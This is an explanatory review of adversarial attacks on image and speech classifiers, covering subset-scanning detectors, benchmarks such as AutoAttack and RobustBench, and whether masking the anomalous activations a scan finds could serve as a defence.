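# From detecting adversarial attacks to resisting them: masking anomalous activations and training classifiers on them

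## Adversarial examples, detectors and how defences are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. The altered copy looks like the original to a person, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the copy a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied the problem in neural networks since 2013, and much of their work has aimed at models that keep giving the right label under attack. Others have built detectors, which are programs that flag tampered inputs. Some detectors also identify the parts of the network that behave abnormally on a tampered input, and in 2018 Speakman and colleagues proposed using those parts for defence, either by switching them off or by training a second classifier on them. Whether a detector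 can be turned into a defence in this way depends a good deal on what counts as a defence and how much the attacker knows.

### How a small change flips an answer

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. Most of the results below come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019, *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*). Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

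The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result for a given picture is the unit's activation. (In image networks, "unit" can also mean a whole channel, a grid of numbers produced by applying the same weights at every position in the picture.) The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

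*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why tiny changes can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 pixel values, where a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and a picture of a cat scores +0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), a limit called the perturbation bound and written ε. Changing one value shifts the score by only about 0.0003. But if the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, all the changes lower the score, by a total of 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. The score drops from +0.5 to −0.46, so the classifier now labels the picture "dog".

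In general the shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the bound on each pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its changes don't line up with the weights, so they mostly cancel. In this example it would typically move the score by about 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That bound is much larger than the one above, but people can still read the digits.

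Deep networks are not linear, and how far the explanation carries over to them is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. A network built from simple piecewise functions divides the space of possible pictures into regions, and it is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation held, a picture and its attacked copy would share a region. They did not, and the path to the attacked copy crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The sum above, which is exact for a linear score, is therefore only a rough guide to a deep network. Either way, a perturbation that changes the final scores has to change activations along the way, and a detector can look for those changes.

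### The attacks, and training against them

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The attacks researchers use most are white-box and rely on the gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel value to increase the model's error, and how steeply the error rises.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the error:

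perturbation = ε · sign(gradient of the error with respect to the picture)

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of this kind and recomputes the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within the bound, and after every step it moves any pixel value outside the bound back inside. The Carlini-Wagner attack optimises the distance between the adversarial example and the clean picture (*AdaGAT*, 2025), making it as small as possible instead of working within a fixed bound.

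Adversarial training, the standard defence, turns these attacks into teaching material. At each training step the developer attacks the current model, then trains it to give the attacked picture its original label. Formally, the aim is to find weights θ that minimise

average over pictures x with label y of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is the perturbation, f_θ the network and L its error. The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner part and trained on clean and attacked digits in equal measure. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (the error stayed between 86% and 90%), which fits the point about direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) replaced the single step with PGD. It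 also justified the procedure with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. For smooth functions, if the attack really has found the worst perturbation, then training on that one example does reduce the worst-case error.

With a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The method also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared published robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained models of the same or a closely related design and found that the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images, on average.

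### An alarm, a refusal and a right answer

Suppose someone tampers with the image of a stop sign so that a car's classifier labels it as a speed limit. A detector might flag the image. If the system only logs the alarm, the car still acts on the wrong label. If the system refuses to classify flagged images, the wrong label does no harm, but the car still lacks the right one. A system fully resists the attack only if it classifies the sign correctly. How much this matters depends on the use. A bank that refuses a suspicious photo of a cheque can ask a clerk to look at it, but a moving car has no such fallback, and an attacker who can trigger refusals at will can use them to cause trouble.

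These outcomes are measured differently. A detector gives each input a score for how suspicious it looks. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In use, the detector flags inputs that score above a chosen threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the bound.

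The table uses invented but consistent numbers for 1,000 clean pictures and 1,000 attacked ones. The detector has an AUROC of 0.99 and a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

| System | AUROC | Clean: right label | Attacked: alarm | Attacked: wrong label | Attacked: right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | none | 950 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The same, with a detector that only warns | 0.99 | 950 | 950 | 1,000 | 0 |
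| The same, with a detector that blocks the answer | 0.99 | about 900 | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, no detector | none | 930 | 0 | 300 | 700 |

An excellent detector leaves the last column at zero, since the AUROC depends only on which inputs are attacked and which are clean. Shuffling the labels "cat", "dog" and "truck" would not change it. The detector is still useful, because blocking the inputs it flags cuts the wrong answers from 1,000 to 50, fewer than adversarial training lets through. But recovering the right label takes a further step, which the detector's score doesn't provide.

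### Fixed attacks and informed attackers

The figure of 950 alarms also depends on an assumption about the attacker. In the easiest kind of test, called a fixed attack, researchers make adversarial examples against the original, undefended network, save them, and run the defended system on them. This measures how well the defence handles inputs that were made without knowledge of it.

An informed attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it, which is known as an "adaptive attack". Against a detector, this attacker searches for a perturbation that both produces a wrong label and keeps the suspicion score below the threshold. If the detector is itself a neural network, PGD can use its gradient along with the classifier's. A detector may catch nearly every fixed example and still miss most of the ones that an informed attacker makes.

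Even without a detector, measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. Robust accuracy is meant to be a worst case, and any single attack can only give an upper limit on it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that classifies 85.04% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under PGD with 20 steps, 48.19% under Carlini-Wagner, 47.51% under PGD with 100 steps and 44.28% under AutoAttack. The model and the perturbation bound were the same throughout, so testing only with FGSM would have overstated the model's robustness by almost 13 points.

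Some defences also stop an attack from finding adversarial examples without removing them. If a network rounds its activations to a few fixed levels, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use it to search, but other methods can still find the adversarial examples. Researchers call this "gradient masking" or "obfuscated gradients". "Hidden gradients" is plainer and avoids confusion with masking in the sense of switching units off.

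*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to address weak testing of defences. It combines four attacks that need no tuning, so a tester cannot set them badly, by accident or on purpose. Two are versions of PGD. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradient, so it may still work where gradients are hidden. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *RobustBench*, a benchmark paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports that AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than the original publications for almost all the defences in a large comparison.

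AutoAttack is still not an informed attack. It runs the same four attacks on every model and doesn't account for a detector unless someone builds the detector into the target. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses it, therefore accepts only defences that a standard test is likely to measure fairly, which means they must have usable gradients, no randomness, and no optimisation loop at inference time. Its maintainers acknowledge on its site that informed attacks are valuable but slow and can't be standardised. When someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower score beside the AutoAttack one. One defence, built on top of an existing robust model, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made against the underlying model.

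### The yardstick

The top model on the current RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images, and it labels 93.68% of clean images correctly. An ordinary model of a related design labels 94.78% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% under attack. The PGD-trained model from 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

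Some papers report higher figures, but these need to be compared with care. MeanSparse, a defence that adds an operation on the activations to that same leading model, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, so Bunzel ranks it first. The leaderboard ranks it second because an attack that works around the added operation lowers this to 73.10%. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% under AutoAttack for a model that the leaderboard does not list. That may well be a real improvement of about a point. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a model that behaves partly at random, under a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs to find its direction. The leaderboard excludes randomness, so that figure isn't comparable with the ones it lists.

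The highest achievable accuracy on attacked pictures probably isn't 100% either. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robustness will level off near 90%, based on how it grew with model size and data. They estimated from a small study with human volunteers that people would also get about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because the attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. They estimate that reaching that level with 2024 methods would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

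## The 2018 proposal and the observations behind it

Both ideas for turning a detector into a defence come from *Subset Scanning Over Neural Network Activations* (2018), by Speakman, Sridharan and colleagues. The paper is mainly about detecting when a network is processing an unusual input, and it borrows a method that statisticians use to look for disease outbreaks. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022), by Wang, Neill and Chen, gives a typical example. Every county reports its Covid-19 cases for the week, and a program searches for the cluster of adjoining counties whose numbers, taken together, differ most from their own past. A modest rise that could be chance in one county is probably not chance if a dozen neighbouring counties show it too.

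Speakman and colleagues replace the counties with the units of a network, case numbers with activations, and past weeks with ordinary pictures. The units don't have to be neighbours, so the method can pick out any group of them. It searches for groups because an average over the whole network would hide a change that affects a few hundred units, and checking each unit alone would miss a change that is small in every unit.

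### From activations to p-values

Speakman and colleagues began the scan by running 9,000 unattacked CIFAR-10 images through a simple convolutional network and recording the activations of its 96,800 units. These background activations show what is normal for each unit.

When a new picture arrives, the program compares each unit's activation with that unit's own background and computes an empirical p-value:

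p = (1 + number of background activations at least as large as the new one) / (1 + number of background pictures)

If 89 of the 9,000 background pictures activated a unit at least as strongly as the new picture does, the unit's p-value is 90/9,001, or about 0.01. The smallest possible p-value is 1/9,001, which occurs when the new picture activates the unit more strongly than any background picture did. For an ordinary picture, a unit's p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about 5% of the units should have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

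The comparison is one-sided, so a small p-value means that a unit is unusually active. A unit whose activation drops to zero gets a p-value of 1, because every background activation is at least zero. This matters because an attack can lower activations as well as raise them. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), which applies the scan to language models, runs it once for each direction because some units shift up and others down.

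Storing the background activations for the CIFAR-10 network takes about 871 million numbers, or 3.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Akumu, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with one histogram per unit, which records only how many background activations fell into each range. On a network that generates paintings, with more than 30,000 units, this cut memory from 834 to 570 megabytes and the time to compute the p-values from 0.033 to 0.009 seconds. The method detected FGSM attacks on handwritten digits about as well as before. For attacks, the paper used the p-values only for detection.

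### Scoring a group of units

The program now has one p-value per unit and needs a score for any group of them. Speakman and colleagues used the Berk-Jones statistic, which compares the share of small p-values in the group with the share that chance would produce. For a group of N units and a threshold α, let N_α be the number of units in the group whose p-values are no larger than α. The score is

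N · KL(N_α/N, α), where KL(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far an observed share a is from an expected share b. The score is zero unless the group has more small p-values than chance predicts.

Suppose five units have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.05. Three of the five, or 60%, are at or below the threshold, when 5% would be expected by chance. The group's score is 5 × KL(0.6, 0.05), or about 5.7. Without the two units with large p-values, every unit is at or below the threshold, so the second term of KL is zero and the score rises to 3 × ln(1/0.05), or about 8.99. The smaller group scores higher because it leaves out the two units that look ordinary.

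The same reasoning makes the search feasible. Five units form 31 possible groups, but 96,800 units form about 2^96,800, a number with more than 29,000 digits. For any fixed threshold, though, the best group is easy to name. Adding a unit whose p-value passes the threshold always raises the score, and adding one that fails always lowers it, so the best group consists of exactly the units that pass. As the threshold rises, units join this group one at a time, in order of their p-values. The program can therefore sort the units and score only the first one, the first two, the first three and so on. With k units in the group, and the threshold set at the largest p-value among them, α_k, the score is k·ln(1/α_k):

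| Units in the group (k) | Largest p-value (α_k) | Score k·ln(1/α_k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 7.82 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 8.99 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

The scan returns the first three units, which score 8.99. No group outside the table can score higher. For example, the units with p-values 0.01 and 0.05 score 2 × ln(20), or 5.99, because leaving out the middle unit lowers the count without lowering the threshold.

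Daniel Neill described this shortcut, called linear-time subset scanning, in 2012. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) gives conditions under which it works for scores of this family. The score must rise with the number of small p-values, fall as the group grows without gaining more small p-values, and be convex. The result is exact, so the program finds the highest-scoring group for each picture. A computer can sort 96,800 numbers in a fraction of a second.

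The last setting is a cap on the threshold, which makes the scan ignore units with p-values above a chosen maximum. In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020), Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues set the cap at 0.5 and suggested that tuning it might improve detection. The cap matters much more for masking than for detection.

### What the scan detected, and where it failed

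In the CIFAR-10 study, the score separated clean pictures from FGSM examples with an AUROC of 0.942 at ε = 0.05, but only 0.520 at ε = 0.01. For the basic Carlini-Wagner attack, the AUROC was about 0.50. The scan therefore worked well on perturbations larger than those defences usually face (the RobustBench leaderboard uses a bound of 8/255, or 0.031) and hardly at all on much smaller ones. The Carlini-Wagner result fits this pattern because that attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label. An image can evidently be misclassified while its total score stays within the normal range.

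Two years later, in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* (2020), Cintas, Speakman and colleagues moved the scan to an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It assigns no labels and can be trained without attacked examples. They used 7,000 pictures as background and tested on 1,500 clean pictures and 1,500 attacked ones that had all fooled a separate classifier. The pictures came from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing. The table shows the AUROC against BIM at ε = 0.01 for selected layers, ordered from the input towards the output.

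| Autoencoder layer | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 0.964 | 1.0 |
| Pooling 1 | 0.972 | 1.0 |
| Convolution 2 | 0.519 | 0.975 |
| Convolution 3 | 0.500 | 0.382 |
| Convolution 4 | 0.403 | 0.270 |
| Convolution 6 | 0.342 | 0.259 |
| Convolution 7 (output) | 0.594 | 0.693 |

Detection was nearly perfect in the first two layers, but on Fashion-MNIST the signal was gone by the second convolution. Cintas and colleagues attribute this loss to the autoencoder's compressed middle layers, which map an unfamiliar picture onto the nearest familiar pattern and so remove the disturbance from the activations. Results were similar for FGSM and for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, was somewhat harder to detect on Fashion-MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.859 in the first layer. When the autoencoder's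 training data contained attacked pictures, detection of BIM in that layer fell from 0.964 to 0.909 at 1% contamination and to 0.823 at 9%.

Attacks on colour pictures were harder to detect. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, the autoencoder scan reached 0.755 at ε = 0.10, 0.903 at 0.15 and 0.997 at 0.30. Even the smallest of these perturbations is about three times the leaderboard's bound. The scan still did far better than Defense-GAN, which rebuilds each picture with a generative network and flags the ones it rebuilds badly. Defense-GAN never got above 0.503 on CIFAR-10. But these were all fixed attacks that Cintas and colleagues made against the separate classifier.

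The autoencoder also changes how the anomalous units could be used. In the 2018 study, these units were part of the classifier, so masking them would affect the computation that produces the label. Masking units in a separate autoencoder does not change the classifier's label unless the system passes the reconstructed image to the classifier.

The results for speech recognition were more uneven. Akinwande and colleagues scanned two speech-to-text systems after attacks that made them transcribe a sentence the attacker chose. On DeepSpeech, they tested a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with 800 background recordings, 200 clean ones and 90 attacked ones. The AUROC in the four layers they scanned was 0.283, 0.158, 0.973 and 0.903 on one set of recordings, and 0.568, 0.038, 0.982 and 0.527 on another. The same layer was best on both sets, which is somewhat reassuring, but the 0.98 reported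 in the abstract is the result for that layer, and a user who picked a layer arbitrarily should not expect to match it. On the second system, Lingvo, they tested an attack designed to be inaudible. The best layer reached only 0.755, and the other three scored between 0.479 and 0.571.

The lowest AUROC, 0.038, means that attacked recordings nearly always scored lower than clean ones, so a detector that flagged unusually low scores in that layer would have reached 0.962. The autoencoder's deeper layers show a weaker version of the same reversal. Attacked inputs produced fewer strong activations there than clean inputs did, so a search for excess activity misses them.

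Akinwande and colleagues also considered an informed attacker, who adds a term to the attack to keep the p-values looking ordinary. They argued that this would be very slow, because the attacker would have to cover every layer and every candidate group, and the inaudible attack alone took about ten hours per recording on their machine. They suggested choosing the cap on the threshold at random to make the attack harder. They didn't run such an attack. Slowness is also a weak protection, because an attacker needn't follow the scan's search if a simpler goal, such as keeping activations close to those of a clean recording, also lowers the score.

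*Deep Mining* (Speakman, Cintas and colleagues, 2020) looked for groups of attacked pictures rather than single ones. It searched a batch of CIFAR-10 images, some of them attacked with BIM, for a set of pictures that shared the same overactive units in a 20-layer network. Detection improved as the share of attacked pictures in the batch grew, which helps someone who monitors a stream of inputs. The improvement also suggests that one attack disturbs partly the same units in different pictures, so a defender could in principle choose in advance which units to mask. It does not show whether those units cause the errors.

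### Excess in one layer, absence in another

The proposals for defence came from examining which layers the anomalous units were in. To compare layers of different sizes, Speakman and colleagues measured how strongly each layer is represented in the anomalous subset, dividing the layer's share of the subset by its share of the network's units. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. Suppose a layer holds 10% of all units, and the scan returns 5,000 units, 1,000 of them from that layer. The layer makes up 20% of the subset, so its representation is 2. If only 250 came from it, its representation would be 0.5.

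A raw count would be misleading because the early layers of a convolutional network work on large grids and contain most of the units. They would therefore make up most of almost any subset that the scan returned, whether or not an attack had affected them.

The attacked pictures produced excess activity in Pool 1, an early layer that condenses the output of the convolutions before it. Deeper in the network, in Conv 4 and Pool 2, they lacked activity that clean pictures normally produce. Speakman and colleagues called this an "interference" pattern, in which anomalous activations in the shallow layers suppress the structure that the original image would have produced in deeper ones.

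The scan shows the missing activity only indirectly, as deep layers that contribute fewer units than they do for a clean picture, because the p-values only pick out high activations. This helps explain the weak results of the overall score, k·ln(1/α_k), which depends on how many units pass the threshold but not on which layers they come from. If an attack adds 800 anomalous units in Pool 1 and removes 800 from Conv 4, the total stays the same and the score barely changes, though comparing the layers would reveal the attack.

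"Suppress" implies causation, but the evidence is observational. Attacked pictures showed both excess activity in Pool 1 and missing activity in Conv 4. The excess may have caused the loss. Alternatively, the perturbation may have raised some early units' activity and lowered others', and the lowered units may have caused the loss in the deep layers. FGSM moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so we should expect early units of both kinds. Distinguishing the two explanations would require resetting the overactive units and checking whether the deeper activity returns, which Speakman and colleagues didn't do.

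### The two proposals

Speakman and colleagues suggested two ways to use the anomalous units. One is to mask those in certain layers so that the disturbance doesn't spread to the rest of the network. Pool 1 is the natural candidate, since the excess appears there before the deep layers lose their normal activity. The other is to count the anomalous units in each layer and train a second-stage classifier, using labelled examples, to recognise which pattern of counts marks an attack.

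The authors suggested uses for a detector's output and said explicitly that they weren't offering a defence. They left open how strongly to mask, in which layers, and whether to mask every picture or only those the detector flags.

Masking is meant to change the label, so its success would appear as robust accuracy, whereas counting can at most improve detection. Counting can use the whole interference pattern, including the shortage in the deep layers that the total score leaves out, so it might detect attacks on which the scan alone does no better than guessing. But it requires labelled attacks for training. The scan needs none, which is one of its main advantages, as Cintas and colleagues stress for the autoencoder.

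### An ordinary picture has a most anomalous subset too

A search for the most anomalous group of activations always finds one, even on a clean picture. There, the group results from chance and from whatever is distinctive about the picture, and it can be surprisingly large.

The formula for the score shows that the scan can return a large group of units even for a clean picture. If the picture's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 96,800 × α units pass a threshold α, and their score is 96,800 × α × ln(1/α). This is greatest when α = 1/e, or about 0.37. With no cap on α, or with a cap of 0.5, the scan would therefore return about 35,600 units, more than a third of the network. Real networks should give somewhat smaller groups, since units that output zero have a p-value of 1 and never join, but the groups could still be large enough to make switching off whatever the scan returns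 risky.

The alarm still works despite this, because it compares a picture's score with the scores of clean pictures. This is a bigger problem for masking. If an attack pushes 2,000 of the 96,800 units to p-values of 0.001 or less and leaves the rest alone, the best score rises from about 35,600 to about 36,900. If units varied independently, chance would move the clean score by only about 150, and the alarm would be nearly perfect. But the group with the best score contains about 34,800 units, and the attack disturbed only 2,000 of them, about 6%, so masking the group would mostly remove normal activity.

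Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in graphs. They planted an anomaly in 100 connected nodes of a 7,066-node network and ran the standard scan. It returned a group of 900 nodes, of which only 75, or 8%, were among those planted. The planted group scored 289, but the returned group scored about 1,100 because it included nearly every node that had a fairly small p-value by chance. Even with nothing planted, the scan returned large groups with high scores. Unlike in the 2018 setting, the nodes of a group in a graph have to be connected, but the scan fails for the same reason. The score compares the chosen group with a randomly chosen one, even though the program picked the group because it looks extreme.

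Wang and colleagues partly fixed this by replacing the expected share of small p-values in a random group with the share that the best group of the same size would reach by chance. The scan then returned a much smaller group, closer to the planted one. A stricter cap on the threshold is cruder but would also help. In the imagined attack, a cap of 0.05 would shrink the group to about 6,700 units, 30% of them disturbed, and a cap of 0.001 would isolate the 2,000 disturbed units almost perfectly. The strict cap works only because the attack makes those units so extreme. If the attack raised 20,000 units slightly, a strict cap would miss most of them.

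A defender could also apply the mask only to pictures the detector flags, which would leave most clean pictures unmasked. But the defence would then miss the attacks that the detector misses. The detector's AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack is about 0.50, so it would flag attacked pictures no more often than clean ones.

### Removing activity and restoring it

Even if the scan has found the right units, whether masking them helps depends on how the attack changed the network. In a hypothetical example, a unit deep in the network takes input from two earlier units, A and B. Its activation is A − B, or zero if the difference is negative, and the correct label depends on that activation.

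| Case | A | B | Deeper unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Attack raises B | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Attack raises B, defender masks B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Attack raises B, defender masks A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack lowers A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Attack lowers A, defender masks B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the attack works by raising B, the interference account is right and masking works as intended. Setting B to zero and recomputing the later layers brings the deeper unit back to 1.0, close to its clean value of 0.8. Scaling B down to its usual 0.2 would restore the clean value exactly. If the masked group also includes A, which may just be responding strongly to something actually in the picture, masking removes the evidence for the correct label as well as the disturbance.

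In the last two rows the attack has lowered A instead. A one-sided scan doesn't list A, and if it did, masking would only lower it from 0.1 to zero. The activations no longer contain the information that A should have been 1.0, and switching off units can't restore it. For the same reason, masking inside Conv 4 or Pool 2 can't repair the shortage that Speakman and colleagues found there. The mask has to act earlier, on a cause of the shortage. A defence that filled in missing activity would need to estimate what the clean picture would have produced, but the scan only records what is normal for each unit over thousands of different pictures.

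The scan needs the network's activations before it can choose which units to mask, so the program must run the network twice, once to find the units and once with them masked. In the second run, the later layers receive a pattern of zeros that may be unlike anything in their training, so even a well-chosen mask could cause a new mistake.

### Whether anyone has tried it

Nobody appears to have published a test that masks the group of units a subset scan returns and then checks the labels. The same researchers' later work on attacks covered only detection. Akinwande and colleagues and Cintas and colleagues both proposed future research on the anomalous units, but for visualising and explaining networks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, includes the IBM researchers' scan as a detector. Its documentation page, *art.defences.detector.evasion*, describes functions that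 flag inputs and return scores for clean and attacked samples, but lists none that masks units.

Such a test would not be difficult to run. A researcher could mask the units that the scan selects in Pool 1, count the correct labels on attacked and clean pictures, and compare the results with those from masking the same number of randomly chosen units in that layer. Without that comparison, it would be unclear whether an improvement came from the scan's choice of units or simply from masking part of the layer.

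No known study seems to have tested the counting proposal either, by training a classifier to recognise attacks from the scan's counts per layer. The toolbox includes a detector that trains a second-stage classifier directly on the activations of a chosen layer, without using the scan. Other researchers have trained classifiers on different measures of anomalous activity, and their results are more relevant to the general idea than to these particular features.

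The closest thing to a direct test of the 2018 proposal used language models. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) gave models statements that matched or didn't match a given character, such as a political conservative or a utilitarian, and used the scan to find the activations that distinguished the matching statements. A classifier given only those activations did as well on test statements as one given all 4,096 in the layer. The units a scan selects can therefore carry enough information for a second-stage classifier, at least when nobody is trying to disguise the input. But the classifier used activation values from a single layer, while the 2018 proposal called for counts across several. The scan also reduced the size of the classifier's input without improving its accuracy.

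## What proof and arithmetic say about the step from alarm to defence

Once a detector has flagged a picture, the system can refuse to label it, pass it to a person, or try to work out the right label anyway, for example by masking anomalous units. Even without a direct test of masking, arithmetic and proof set some limits on what the system can do after an alarm, whatever the detector measures.

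### When refusing is enough

Refusal is enough when there is a fallback, such as the clerk who checks a suspicious cheque. It is not enough when the system has to act anyway, like the car at the tampered stop sign. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) points out that braking at every alarm would not solve the car's problem, because tampering with a speed limit sign could then make the car stop in moving traffic.

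*ATRO* (2020), a method that combines adversarial training with refusal, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label and a loss of c, which is less than 1/2, to a refusal. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, its expected loss is p, so the system should refuse whenever p is greater than c. If c were 0, the system could refuse every input without any loss.

Tests of detectors usually penalise refusals of clean images but not of attacked ones, however small the perturbation. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can hide a weakness in CCAT, an existing defence that refuses inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. On handwritten digits, CCAT refused only 1.82% of clean images, and it labelled correctly or refused 75.50% of images attacked with perturbations of up to ε = 0.4 per pixel. Yet for 99.30% of the test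 digits, an attacker who only wanted the system to stop working could trigger a refusal with a perturbation of at most 0.02 per pixel, one-twentieth of that bound.

### Repairing a flagged picture

Many attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, so they stop just after the label flips. This leaves the adversarial example very close to the boundary with its original class. Morimoto and colleagues therefore recover the original label by attacking the picture a second time. Their program uses the gradient to move the picture in the direction that lowers the current label's score. When the label changes, the program returns the new one as the answer. The method needs no training and works with any detector.

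They tested it against seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset. It recovered the original label more than 90% of the time for every combination. On CIFAR-10 the lowest rate was 91%, against LocalSearch, a black-box attack that changes a few pixels heavily, and the other six rates were at least 99%. The second attack usually changed the picture very little. BIM had moved the CIFAR-10 pictures by an average distance of 0.27, and a repair that also used BIM moved them by only 0.0008.

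The repair worked much less well when FGSM pushed a picture towards a label to which the classifier assigned a low probability. For the fifth-ranked label, it recovered only 12% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and about 17% of the digits. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations were about nine times the size of those aimed at the second-ranked label, and the repair often moved the picture into another wrong class. Against BIM, which reached the fifth-ranked label with a much smaller perturbation, the repair still recovered about 85%.

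All of these attacks were fixed, and Morimoto and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the repair. The FGSM results suggest that such an attacker would push the picture further past the boundary, or to a place where the nearest other class is also wrong. An even easier attack would be to perturb a correctly labelled picture just enough to set off the alarm, because the repair always changes the label and would therefore make it wrong.

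The same thing happens without an attacker whenever the detector raises a false alarm. Morimoto and colleagues combined their repair with A2D, a detector that measures how hard it is to change a picture's label and flags pictures whose labels change easily. With one version of A2D, about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures got correct labels, but only 85.7% of clean ones did, exactly the share of clean pictures that the detector had not flagged. A version that was more cautious about flagging kept 96.4% of the clean labels but got only about 74% of the attacked pictures right.

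### Most alarms are false

How much these false alarms matter depends on how common attacks are. Take a detector that catches 95% of attacked inputs and has a false alarm rate of 5%, and suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs:

| | Attacked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarm | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| No alarm | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |

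Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms (1.9%) come from real attacks. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are.

Checking every flagged picture by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take more than 420 hours. If we assume for simplicity that the classifier labels every clean picture correctly and every attacked one wrongly, refusing all flagged pictures prevents 950 wrong answers but causes 49,950 unnecessary refusals. Each flagged picture then has a 1.9% chance of being labelled wrongly, so under the cost model above, refusing is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 54 times as harmful as a refusal. That may well be true for a payment system, but it is unlikely to be true for a program that sorts holiday photos.

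The system makes 1,000 errors without any defence and at least 50,000 with a repair that always changes the label. The 50,000 errors are the 50 attacks that the detector missed and the 49,950 clean pictures whose correct labels the repair overwrites.

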